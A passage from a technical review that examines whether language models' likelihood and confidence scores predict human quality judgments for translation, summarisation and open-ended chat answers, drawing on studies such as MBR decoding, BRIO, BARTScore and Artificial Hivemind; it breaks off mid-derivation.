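The correlations were lowest for German and Chinese, the languages with the most training data. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute this mainly to the narrow range of quality, since nearly all the German translations were good. A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the confidence score is just as accurate. For example, if a score equals a translation's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, and quality also has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.71. If the standard deviation of quality is only 10 points, the correlation falls to 0.45. Correlations are therefore hard to compare between languages, or between an old system and a better one whose translations are all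 good.

The range of quality only partly explains the differences in correlation. Sinhala had the widest spread of ratings but a lower correlation than Nepali, Estonian or Romanian. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the Sinhala and Nepali models were large relative to their small training sets, which can make a model overconfident.

These correlations are pooled across sentences, because each sentence had only one translation. They may partly reflect how hard each sentence was, and they don't show that likelihood can be used to pick the better of two translations of the same sentence.

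A translation's mean log-probability can be a very poor guide to its quality. In one pair of Estonian–English examples, the translations had mean log-probabilities of -0.50 and -0.48, but raters gave the first 62 points and the second only 1. The bad translation mixed very probable function words, such as "the" and "of", with improbable content words, so the average didn't show how improbable the content words were.

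The averaged likelihood in the table comes from dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units (30% here). Fomicheva and colleagues scored each translation 30 times, with different units switched off each time, and averaged the results. This raised the correlation for all six language pairs. Without dropout, the model was almost as confident on Estonian sentences far from the training data (a mean log-probability of -0.445) as on familiar ones (-0.440). With dropout, the gap was wider, at -0.685 against -0.592.

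A better translation system doesn't necessarily have more informative probabilities. On 400 Estonian sentences, randomly sampled translations had a lower mean rating than beam search translations (42 against 59), but their likelihood correlated slightly better with the ratings (0.533 against 0.482). That difference is small enough to be chance, and sampled translations probably vary more in quality, which alone would raise the correlation. Combining four models gave both the highest mean rating (61) and the highest correlation (0.538).

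Longer training made the probabilities less informative about translation quality. Over 60 passes through the training data, scores from Meteor, another automatic comparison with a reference, levelled off while their correlation with likelihood fell. A model that already predicts most of its training words correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, so its confidence keeps growing after its translations stop improving.

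### When experts prefer the less probable translation

If the most probable translation isn't the best, what should a system choose instead? Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which looks for the translation that agrees best with everything the model might have written. It works as follows:

1. Draw many translations of the source sentence at random from the model. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000.
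2. Take one of them as a candidate, and treat every sample in turn as if it were a human reference translation.
3. Use an automatic metric to score the candidate against each of these references, and average the scores.
4. Repeat this for every candidate, and keep the one with the highest average.

If the samples are y₁ to y_N and u(h, y) is the metric's score for candidate h against reference y, the choice is

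$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u(h, y_i)$$

Suppose two of ten samples are copies of the source and the other eight are different good translations, so the copy is the most frequent output. Suppose the metric gives 1 to identical texts, 0.8 to two different good translations, and 0.1 to a good translation compared with a copy. The copy then averages 0.28, and each good translation averages 0.68. MBR picks a good translation because similar translations raise one another's averages, even when each is rare. The method still depends on the model's probabilities, since more probable translations appear more often among the samples, but it doesn't rank individual translations by probability.

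The choice of metric matters a great deal. BLEU, chrF and YiSi all reward overlap with the reference, either in the characters and words themselves or in their meanings as a neural network represents them. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings, and it can give a high score to a translation that is worded quite differently. Professional translators marked the errors in each method's output for an English–German test set, using the MQM scheme in which lower scores are better:

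| English–German translations | Log-likelihood | Expert error score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | -11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | -11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | -13.2 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | -11.4 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | -18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | -24.4 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | -38.0 | 0.388 |

The BLEURT translations were much less probable than the beam-search ones, and experts found significantly fewer errors in them. The human translations were the least probable and had by far the fewest errors. With BLEURT 0.2, major errors from terms that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98.

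A German–English example suggests why. The source describes an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search produced the literal "with announcement", with a log-likelihood of -2.82. A human translator wrote "predictably", and the model gave that sentence a log-likelihood of -18.1. The model thus assigned the wrong translation about four million times the probability of the right one. Word-for-word translations use common words and are easy to predict, but a good translation often needs rarer ones.

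The results from German into English were less clear. BLEURT 0.2 lowered the error score from 0.345 to 0.272, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The human translation was again the least probable, but this time its critical errors made it the worst, at 0.447, so an improbable translation may be either skilful or wrong.

These experiments show that people can prefer a set of less probable translations, but probability may still be useful for ranking. Freitag and colleagues also used BLEURT, which compared translations with a human reference, to rank the English–German beam-search translation among the 1,000 samples for each sentence. Its median rank was 181, so by that measure the high-probability translation was typically better than about four-fifths of random samples. The MBR choice ranked much higher, with a median of 8. Choosing a high-probability translation seems to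 avoid much of the model's worst output but not to find its best.

MBR also needs a good model. With the researchers' 375-million-parameter model, professional translators rated MBR with BLEURT 0.2 above beam search, at 4.67 against 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 6. When the researchers switched to a 93-million-parameter model, MBR's rating fell to 3.55, below beam search at 4.31.

### Training the probabilities to follow quality

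MBR is slow because the system has to generate many translations and compare them. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) instead changed the model so that its better translations became more probable, in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*. They call this calibration, but the word usually means making probabilities match rates of success, which their method doesn't do.

The experiments mainly used Tower, a family of large language models specialised for translation, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training material for every target language was the same 2,009 English sentences. In the main version of the method, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 translations of each sentence. CometKiwi-XXL, a network that estimates translation quality without a reference translation, scored each translation. The model being trained then computed its own log-likelihood for each one.

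Write zᵢ for the log-likelihood of translation i and qᵢ for its quality score. The averages (μ) and standard deviations (σ) cover the k translations of a single source sentence. The main part of the training loss is the negative of the Pearson correlation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pearson}} = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{z_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z} \cdot \frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

Suppose three translations have log-likelihoods of -10, -12 and -14, and quality scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Log-likelihood falls in a straight line as quality rises, so the correlation is -1 and the loss is at its maximum of 1. Training lowers the loss by making the third translation more probable relative to the first. The loss reaches its minimum of -1 when log-likelihood rises in a straight line with quality.

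The correlation depends only on relative values, so a model could have a high correlation while giving every translation a tiny probability. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues added a second term that trains the model to produce the highest-scoring translation of each sentence. They also tested training the model on its own samples instead of GPT-4o-mini's, which also improved translation quality.

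#### Did likelihood become a better quality estimate?

Wu and colleagues compared translation models' probabilities with expert MQM quality scores from WMT22, the 2022 edition of an annual machine-translation contest. They measured the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of scores, and reported it on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. For English–German, ordinary fine-tuning on the best-scoring translations raised the correlation from about 51.5 to 54.0 as the number of training examples grew from 400 to 2,000. That gain didn't appear consistently in other languages. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations but hardly changed the correlation.

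Calibration raised the correlation much further. The paper plots the new values without giving the numbers, but the calibrated 13-billion-parameter model overtook CometKiwi, the estimator used for comparison. *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022) reports an English–German correlation of 56.1 for the CometKiwi entry in the contest, 63.5 for the best entry and 45.5 for the organisers' baseline. These figures may not be directly comparable with the paper's, because the contest had 1,005 development sentences and 511 test sentences for this language pair, and Wu and colleagues say only that they used approximately 1,000.

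According to Zerva and colleagues, a single older system, mBART50, produced all the translations that the Tower models scored, in both the development and test sets. The result therefore shows that Tower's likelihood can be used to judge another system's translations, but not that Tower is less confident when it makes a mistake itself, which is what a user would want from a confidence score. A model may give a high probability to its own characteristic errors, and those errors might not appear in mBART50's output.

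This correlation is also pooled across source sentences, with only one translation of each, so it cannot show whether the better of two translations gets the higher likelihood. Some of the correlation may come from sentences that were hard for both mBART50 and Tower. Giving harder sentences lower likelihoods could raise the correlation, but the main loss does not directly train the model to do this, because adding the same amount to every log-likelihood for one source sentence leaves the loss unchanged.

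#### Did beam search find better translations?

Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about choosing between translations of the same sentence. They compared beam search, which kept five candidates, with best-of-N selection, in which the model generated N translations and CometKiwi-XXL chose one. A different metric, COMET, scored the results of both methods. Beam search did worse than best-of-10 before calibration, but roughly matched best-of-100 afterward, using a small fraction of the computation.

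This tests the model's probabilities for its own translations, and calibration clearly made those probabilities more useful for finding good ones. But calibration also improved the best-of-N results at every sample size, which suggests that the model's translations got better in general. Beam search would benefit from that even if the model had not become any better at ranking translations.

Human raters also scored the translations higher after calibration. For each language pair, bilingual speakers rated 200 translations from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral version of Tower before and after calibration, without knowing which was which. For English–Chinese, the calibrated model's translation scored higher in 106 cases, lower in 32 and the same in 62. The mean score rose from 4.77 to 5.49 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the number of perfect scores from 67 to 137. For English–Russian, the calibrated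 model's translation scored higher in 93 cases, lower in 44 and the same in 63. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Could the model be learning the metric's mistakes?

Calibration trains the model to give higher probability to translations that an automatic metric scores higher. If the metric gives high scores to a certain kind of bad translation, the model will learn to make that kind more probable. The correlation in the training loss would still improve.

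An experiment by Freitag and colleagues shows how far a metric can diverge from human judgment. They took 1,000 random samples for each English–German sentence and picked the one that scored highest on COMET-QE, an earlier metric that needs no reference translation. With the 2021 version of COMET-QE, the metric's score rose from 10.9 for beam search to 12.8, but professional translators' ratings fell from 4.47 to 3.44 out of 6. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. Random samples include some very strange texts, and if the metric scores just one of them too highly, that text can be chosen over better translations. MBR is less vulnerable to this because a text unrelated to the source will rarely resemble the other samples.

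The danger in calibration is probably smaller, since the training translations came from a strong model with its least likely tokens cut off. Newer metrics may also be harder to fool. Wu and colleagues tested for the problem by calibrating with each of three metrics and then scoring the results with all three. The table gives the gains over the Mistral version of Tower:

| Metric used in calibration | Gain on COMET | Gain on XCOMET | Gain on CometKiwi-XXL |
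|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| XCOMET | +1.0 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | +1.2 | +2.7 | +3.5 |

All three metrics improved, whichever one the researchers used for training. This suggests that the model did not just learn the quirks of one metric, because the other two should then have shown little gain. Training on COMET even raised the COMET score less than training on either of the others did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to COMET's use of a reference translation, which penalises good translations worded differently from the reference.

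But all three metrics belong to the COMET family from the translation company Unbabel, so they may share mistakes, and a model that learned a shared mistake would score higher on all three. The comparison with CometKiwi has a similar weakness. The calibrated model learned from the scores of a later and larger version of CometKiwi, which may partly explain why it overtook the original. Wu and colleagues stress that their method uses no human-annotated data, but the CometKiwi networks learned from human ratings.

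The human ratings in Chinese and Russian are a better answer, because a model that had mainly learned to exploit flaws in the metric would not have won so many of those comparisons. But raters compared only each model's final translations, so the ratings don't rule out that a model writes better translations overall and still gives its highest probabilities to those with errors the metric doesn't detect.

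## Does confidence identify the better summary?

A translator has to convey everything in the source sentence, but a summariser has to leave out most of the article. Two good summaries may share few facts, so a good summary can get a low probability simply because of the facts it includes. A fluent, probable summary can also contain a false statement or omit something important. Readers choosing between two summaries weigh fluency, accuracy and choice of facts together. Faithfulness only requires that the article support every statement in the summary, and confidence might predict it without predicting which summary people prefer.

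### Likelihood as a check on faithfulness

*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) scores summaries from many systems using the probabilities of BART, a model that reads one text and writes another. Its faithfulness score is the length-normalised likelihood of the summary given the article. The paper also tests a version of BART trained further on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles whose bullet-point highlights serve as reference summaries.

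One test paired each of 373 source sentences with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence. BART with summarisation training gave the correct one a higher probability in 83.6% of cases, almost the same as the human accuracy of 83.9%. BART without that training did so in 68.4%. Both summaries in a pair had the same source, so this was a within-prompt comparison.

Two further datasets had about 240 summaries each, all from a single system, so their correlations are pooled across articles. Likelihood correlated with human judgments of factual correctness at 0.735 on CNN/DailyMail, but at only 0.184 on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The difference may come from copying. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 88% of the words in CNN/DailyMail reference summaries are taken from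 the article, against 64% for XSum. A copied sentence is both probable and faithful. When summaries are mostly reworded, fair paraphrases and invented claims can both have low likelihood, so likelihood may not distinguish them.

Likelihood also did well on long documents. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) found that BARTScore, which is based on likelihood, was the best of the factuality measures it compared. The paper suggests that summarisation models are "aware" of their possible errors, but its evidence doesn't establish this, because the model that computes BARTScore need not be the one that wrote the summary.

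### Likelihood and ratings of quality

Yuan and colleagues also compared likelihood with human ratings of several qualities. The table gives Spearman correlations for SummEval, the public dataset of rated news summaries, and for Newsroom, which has 60 articles with seven summaries each.

| Human rating | ROUGE-1 | BART likelihood | With summarisation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: factual consistency | 0.160 | 0.311 | 0.382 |
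| SummEval: coherence | 0.167 | 0.322 | 0.448 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.115 | 0.248 | 0.356 |
| SummEval: informativeness | 0.326 | 0.264 | 0.356 |
| Newsroom: coherence | 0.095 | 0.679 | 0.653 |
| Newsroom: informativeness | 0.130 | 0.646 | 0.616 |

ROUGE-1, the usual automatic score for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a reference. On SummEval, likelihood was much better than ROUGE-1 at predicting fluency and coherence, but barely better at predicting informativeness, and worse at predicting informativeness when the model had no summarisation training. This makes sense if likelihood is better at detecting awkward or incoherent text than at judging which facts a summary should contain. The choice of systems probably contributes a lot to the high Newsroom figures. Yuan and colleagues note that the seven systems differ clearly in quality, which makes their summaries easy to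 rank.

In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) tried to make likelihood measure a particular quality by naming that quality in the prompt. To score fluency, for example, they asked for "a fluent and grammatical summary" and measured how probable the existing summary was as a response. They tested 19 models, with 80 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that such instructions could make the scores more reliable. However, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback was a worse scorer than an earlier version in most settings.

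Fu and colleagues computed correlations within each article's set of summaries, but those summaries came from different systems. Ranking several attempts by one model is harder because they tend to be closer in quality.

### Training summarisers to rank their own candidates

In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had BART write several summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article, then compared the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores. These averaged 54.0 and 33.5 on ROUGE-1. Even so, BART gave the higher-scoring summary a higher probability only 54.8% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

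They blame the usual training method, which shows the model one reference summary per article and raises that summary's probability. A model that met this objective perfectly would give every other summary a probability of zero, so the objective doesn't train it to rank two imperfect summaries.

BRIO adds a ranking loss. Let S₁ be the candidate with the best ROUGE score, S₂ the next best, and so on, and let f(S) be the log-likelihood of a candidate, adjusted for length. The loss is

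$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j>i} \max\bigl(0,\ f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr)$$

where λ is a small margin. Suppose λ is 0.1, the best candidate scores -0.9 and the second best scores -0.7. The pair adds 0.3 to the loss, and it keeps adding something until the better candidate scores at least 0.1 above the other. The full method keeps the usual loss on the reference summary as well, because a model trained on ranking alone could score summaries but no longer write them.

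After this training, the model gave the better summary of each pair a higher probability 79.6% of the time. It still had difficulty ranking all 16 candidates for an article, although the average within-article correlation between its probabilities and ROUGE scores rose from 0.047 to 0.184 for its own candidates and from 0.121 to 0.277 for candidates from another summariser, PEGASUS.

The training also removed a stock phrase. About 3% of the reference summaries in the test set contain "click here", which invites readers to follow a link on the news site. BART had learned to use the phrase and included it in 96 of its summaries, where it added nothing about the story. The BRIO model never used it. Liu and colleagues think the model learned that candidates with the phrase rarely got high ROUGE scores.

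Zhao and colleagues used a similar ranking loss, but they ordered the candidates by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the reference. They then tested what happens when a model samples 20 summaries and keeps the most probable. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores before and after the extra training:

| Dataset | Before: one sample | Before: most probable of 20 | After: one sample | After: most probable of 20 |
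|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.09 | 44.25 | 44.68 | 45.78 |
| XSum | 43.76 | 46.06 | 44.35 | 47.19 |
| SAMSum (chats) | 50.51 | 50.53 | 52.55 | 53.78 |
| Reddit stories | 25.33 | 21.87 | 29.85 | 31.04 |

Before the extra training, choosing the most probable summary helped on XSum, made almost no difference on CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, and clearly hurt results on Reddit. One possible reason is that XSum summaries are all single sentences in a similar style, while Reddit users summarise their own stories in very different styles and lengths. After the training, choosing the most probable summary helped on all four datasets.

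Both teams measured success by similarity to reference summaries, so these experiments don't show that readers would agree with the new rankings. A direct alternative is to train on readers' choices. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Stiennon and others, who trained a reward model on human judgments of summaries. Training a summariser to score well on that reward model produced better summaries than training it on ROUGE.

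General-purpose language models can now write good summaries without fine-tuning on article–summary pairs, so there is less need for methods like BRIO. Researchers also increasingly use an LLM judge instead of computing the summary's probability. To check faithfulness, they use programs that split a summary into claims and look for evidence for each.

### Choosing among a newer model's summaries

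Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, compared ways of choosing among 16 summaries of the same article, using 300 articles from CNN/DailyMail. Two instruction-trained open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the summaries. The method they propose, ModeX, looks for the summary most similar to the others:

1. For each pair of summaries, divide the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two together. Do the same for two-word and three-word sequences, and add the three results.
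2. Treat the summaries as a network in which similar ones have stronger links, and split it in two where the links are weak.
3. If the two groups are separate enough, keep the larger one and try to split it again. Otherwise stop.
4. From the group that remains, choose the summary with the highest total similarity to the rest.

ModeX works much like minimum Bayes risk decoding with a word-overlap metric. Despite its name, it doesn't look for the single most probable text, and it doesn't use the model's probabilities at all. "Police arrested two men" and "Police arrested three men" share three of five distinct words, one of five two-word sequences and no three-word sequences, so their similarity is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. "Officers detained a pair of suspects" has a similarity of zero to the first sentence, although it could describe the same event.

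| Choice among 16 summaries | Qwen, ROUGE-1 | Llama, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single output | 32.95 | 33.97 |
| Lowest perplexity | 34.28 | 34.41 |
| Self-certainty | 32.29 | 32.42 |
| LLM judge | 32.68 | 34.54 |
| Reward model | 33.46 | 35.68 |
| ModeX | 34.28 | 35.79 |

For Qwen, choosing the summary with the lowest perplexity beat both the LLM judge and the reward model, while self-certainty did worse than taking a single output. But the perplexity and ModeX rows for Qwen are identical on all four of the paper's summary scores, which include BLEU and two other versions of ROUGE. Two different selection rules are very unlikely to match like this over 300 articles, so this is probably a copying error. ModeX has the same four scores in a separate comparison in the appendix, which suggests that the perplexity row is the wrong one.

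The Llama rows do differ, but choosing the summary with the lowest perplexity raises the score by only 0.44 points, less than the single-output score's standard deviation of 0.49 across 16 runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that choosing by perplexity gives better summaries.

The self-certainty result is also hard to interpret because it is unclear which score Choi and Li computed. They describe the method as choosing the output with the lowest negative log-likelihood, but self-certainty is supposed to measure how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform. If they divided the log-likelihood by length, the self-certainty and perplexity rows would match.

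Even with correct figures, ROUGE would show only which summaries share more words with the reference. The reward model and the LLM judge may have chosen summaries that readers would prefer but that used different words or covered different facts from the reference.

### Whose verdict counts?

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results when they asked LLM judges to compare human and model summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources were Chinese novels, science papers, news, recorded talks and EU laws. Three people rated each summary and ranked the six summaries of each source without knowing who had written them.

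Human raters preferred the human summary to the model's in 66–90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They found the human summaries more informative and faithful, but GPT's and Claude's more coherent. The five models also judged the summaries, excluding their own, and preferred the human one in 70–95% of comparisons. On individual qualities, they agreed with the human majority about which summary was better in 72–84% of cases. When the researchers let models judge their own work too, GPT's summaries overtook the human ones on coherence and conciseness, and Gemini's overtook them on coherence.

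*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had nine LLM judges, most of them small, choose between human and model summaries of the same article. The judges rarely chose the human summary. The study used only articles with human summaries of about 100 words, taken from CNN/DailyMail and from WikiSum, a set of how-to articles. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the judge chose the same summary both times. Eight of the nine judges preferred model summaries more strongly when those summaries shared fewer words with the human one.

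The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Fang and colleagues used smaller judges, other texts and a prompt that asked only for the name of the best summary, whereas the larger judges also had to rate four qualities. Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings, so we can't tell whether readers would have disagreed with their judges. But the judges would often have rejected the summary with the highest ROUGE score, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one. A confidence score could therefore look useful when compared with either ROUGE or these judges, and useless when compared with the other.

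Even faithfulness scores depend on how researchers check them. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked claims only against the source, human summaries of science papers scored 0.69, below the models' average of 0.74. The human summaries scored higher than the models' when the check also allowed evidence from the web. The writers had added true background for general readers that was not in the papers. A likelihood score that conditions only on the source would probably penalise such additions too, since it doesn't separately measure whether a surprising statement is true.

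## Do people prefer stories and chat answers that models find likely?

A request for a joke, a motto or a short story gives the writer far more freedom than a translation or summary, which has to match its source. Readers might like a predictable answer because it is clear and competent, or dislike it because they have read something similar before. The most direct evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang and colleagues compared perplexity, reward models and LLM judges with many people's ratings of the same chat answers.

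### Perplexity against reward models and LLM judges

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 open-ended queries from 37,426 short ones that people had sent to GPT-4. These included requests for a joke about electric vehicles and a motto for a self-help page. For each of 50 such queries, they collected answers from a large set of models, grouped similar answers into 15 clusters and took one from each cluster.

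Taking one answer per cluster gives rare answers much more weight than they have in everyday use. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. They dispute the main claim of *Artificial Hivemind*, that different models give strikingly similar answers. They object that the original study measured similarity against answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. This criticism does not affect the original study's human ratings, which are separate.

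Jiang and colleagues recruited native English speakers online, and 25 of them rated each answer. The instructions reserved the top score of 5 for answers that were highly relevant, accurate and comprehensive. Each answer's human score was the average of its 25 ratings.

The language-model score is negative perplexity, so a higher score means a more predictable answer. Jiang and colleagues computed it under 56 open models. They also tested six reward models and two LLM judges, GPT-4o and a small open model called Prometheus. Each judge rated every answer from 1 to 5 under two sets of instructions, giving four judge scores. The correlations are mostly labelled Pearson in the main text but Spearman in the table captions. If they are Spearman, length-normalised likelihood would give exactly the same results as perplexity.

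For each prompt, the same study also collected 25 choices between the two answers in each of ten pairs. Jiang and colleagues correlated these preferences with the difference between the two answers' automatic scores. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, this comparison removes differences between prompts, which remain in the pooled correlation over all 750 rated answers.

| Automatic score | All answers: average | All answers: best | Same-prompt pairs: lowest | Same-prompt pairs: best |
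|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (56 models) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Reward models (6) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| LLM judges (4 scores) | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Perplexity had the highest average correlation with the ratings of all answers, but it led reward models only because one of them had a correlation of 0.08. The other five reward models averaged 0.38. The best reward model and GPT-4o's best score correlated more strongly with the ratings than any perplexity score did.

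Perplexity's advantage was much clearer when people chose between answers to the same prompt. All 56 perplexity scores predicted those choices better than any judge score did, and only one reward model did better than the weakest perplexity score. The judges may have done badly partly because they rated each answer separately in whole numbers, so two decent answers would often get the same score, leaving no prediction of which one people would choose. Both judges are also old by now (the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024).

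These correlations show that people tended to prefer predictable answers, but they are weak evidence of whether the writer model's confidence predicted preference, because the scoring models mostly rated text that other models had written. The scoring models were also chat models, which developers train on examples or judgments of good answers, so their probabilities may reflect what people like as well as how common a text is.

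Larger scoring models had no clear advantage. On the same-prompt pairs, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.42, while two with 70 billion reached 0.38 and 0.43. If perplexity reflected subtle merits of the writing, larger models would be expected to do better. It probably reflects simpler features that small models also capture, such as fluency and a conventional format.

### Answers of similar quality

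Jiang and colleagues argue that all three kinds of score agree less with people when answers are similar in quality. To test this, they recalculated the correlations on sets of answers with similar average ratings. They selected these sets in several ways, some within each prompt and others across all prompts.

The table shows the results when they kept 40% of the answers, which is about six per prompt or 300 overall. The last column is a calculation of how far the correlation should fall simply because the remaining ratings cover a narrower range. If selection shrinks the standard deviation of the ratings to a fraction u of its original size, a correlation of r becomes

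$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

provided that the underlying relation is a straight line with even scatter. Keeping the middle 40% of a bell curve gives a u of about 0.30.

| Automatic score | All answers | Similar answers within each prompt | Similar answers across prompts | Expected across prompts from narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.15–0.27 | 0.11 |
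| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.10 |
| LLM judges | 0.31 | 0.21–0.24 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.09 |

Across prompts, the correlations fell sharply, but no more than expected from the narrower range, so the drop is weak evidence that any of the scores works especially badly on answers of similar quality. The drop still matters in practice, because a score only loosely related to quality is unreliable for choosing between two good answers.

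When answers were selected within each prompt, perplexity's correlation hardly changed and sometimes rose. The selected answers to each prompt had nearly equal ratings, so most of the remaining variation in ratings was between prompts. Some prompts must have had answers that were both more predictable and better liked. Part of perplexity's pooled correlation therefore reflects differences between prompts, but the results for same-prompt pairs show that these differences don't explain all of it.

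### When readers disagree

An average rating of 3 can mean that everyone found an answer mediocre, or that some people loved it and others hated it. Jiang and colleagues used entropy to find the answers with the most scattered ratings. Perplexity's correlation with the average rating fell to 0.17 for the 120 most disputed answers and to -0.03 for the 60 most disputed. The LLM judges' average correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.29 for the 120 answers and 0.28 for the 60.

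These figures are rough, since a correlation over 60 answers has a standard error of about 0.13. They also depend on how one measures disagreement. Perplexity's correlation for the top 60 was within 0.05 of zero with four of the six measures that Jiang and colleagues tried, but about 0.18 with the other two. One possible reason for the drop is that unconventional answers divide readers and have high perplexity whether or not readers like them on average.

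The pairwise choices gave the opposite result. For the 65% of pairs on which people were most divided, the correlation for GPT-4o's better score fell from 0.24 to 0.03, while the correlations for the perplexity scores were still roughly 0.16 to 0.32. So the study does not establish which kind of score is less affected by disagreement.

Readers of fiction can disagree even more. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. Both stories in a pair had the same premise, but one was written by a model trained for extended reasoning and the other by an older or less specialised model from the same company. Agreement across the judgments was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07.

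If 0.07 is roughly the reliability of one reader's choice, the average of seven readers has a reliability of about 0.35. Even a perfect predictor of the average reader's taste would then correlate at only about 0.59 with these seven readers' average. A low correlation between confidence and preference for stories like these might therefore be due more to the unreliability of the readers' choices than to the model.

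The disagreement seems to reflect more than carelessness. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs, and another in 37%. A gap that large over 60 pairs would be very unlikely if both had chosen at random. The study's statistical models also generally showed more variation between readers than between story pairs. A single score couldn't match both students' preferences, even if it predicted the average preference well.

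### Measuring a bias toward typical text

People may prefer likely text because it tends to be better, or because they like what is familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that familiarity affects preference apart from quality, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure, and judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

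They model the reward that a person gives an answer y to a prompt x as

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$$

Here r<sub>true</sub> is how well the answer does its job, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability a base model assigns to it, and α is the weight people put on likelihood. The paper also includes a noise term. If α is above zero, people prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

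To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chat answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher likelihood per token tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the scoring model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base. The reported p-values, below 10<sup>-14</sup>, suggest that the ± figures are standard errors, in which case the 95% intervals would be about 0.43–0.71 and 0.51–0.79.

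Base models have had no preference training, so their probabilities are a more direct measure of how typical a text is than the perplexity scores in *Artificial Hivemind*.

If these weights apply to likelihood in nats per token, the Bradley–Terry formula can convert them into a chance of being preferred. Suppose two equally correct answers have perplexities of 4 and 8 under the base model. Their mean log-probabilities differ by log 2, or 0.69, so with an α of 0.57 the more predictable answer would win about 60% of the time. With perplexities of 4 and 5, it would win about 53%.

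#### Does matching on correctness isolate familiarity?

Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation, tone, detail and length. If clearer answers also tend to be more probable, the estimate of α includes the value of clarity. A well-organised answer may be more helpful for reasons unrelated to familiarity, so it would be wrong to call a preference for it a bias.

Suppose that, among equally correct answers, these other merits increase by δ on the reward scale for each extra nat of log-probability per token. The fit can't separate that increase from the familiarity effect α, so its estimate is roughly α + δ. An estimate of 0.57 could be entirely a familiarity effect, or it could be a familiarity effect of 0.1 plus 0.47 of real quality. A stricter test would also match the pairs on these other merits, or have writers rephrase the same content in more and less typical words.

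Correctness ratings are also imprecise, so two answers with the same rating may not be equally correct. If the more correct one is usually more probable, this too would inflate α. But matching on these ratings could also make α too low. If people judge familiar text to be truer, as the psychological research suggests, familiarity has already raised the correctness ratings of typical answers, and matching would remove some of the bias the study is meant to measure.

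The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that people find likely text more helpful when correctness ratings are equal, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason.

### How a small preference could reduce variety

Even a modest α could have a large effect on a model trained to earn human approval. Such training commonly rewards the model for answers people like and penalises it for moving away from the base model. It looks for the distribution π that maximises

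$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

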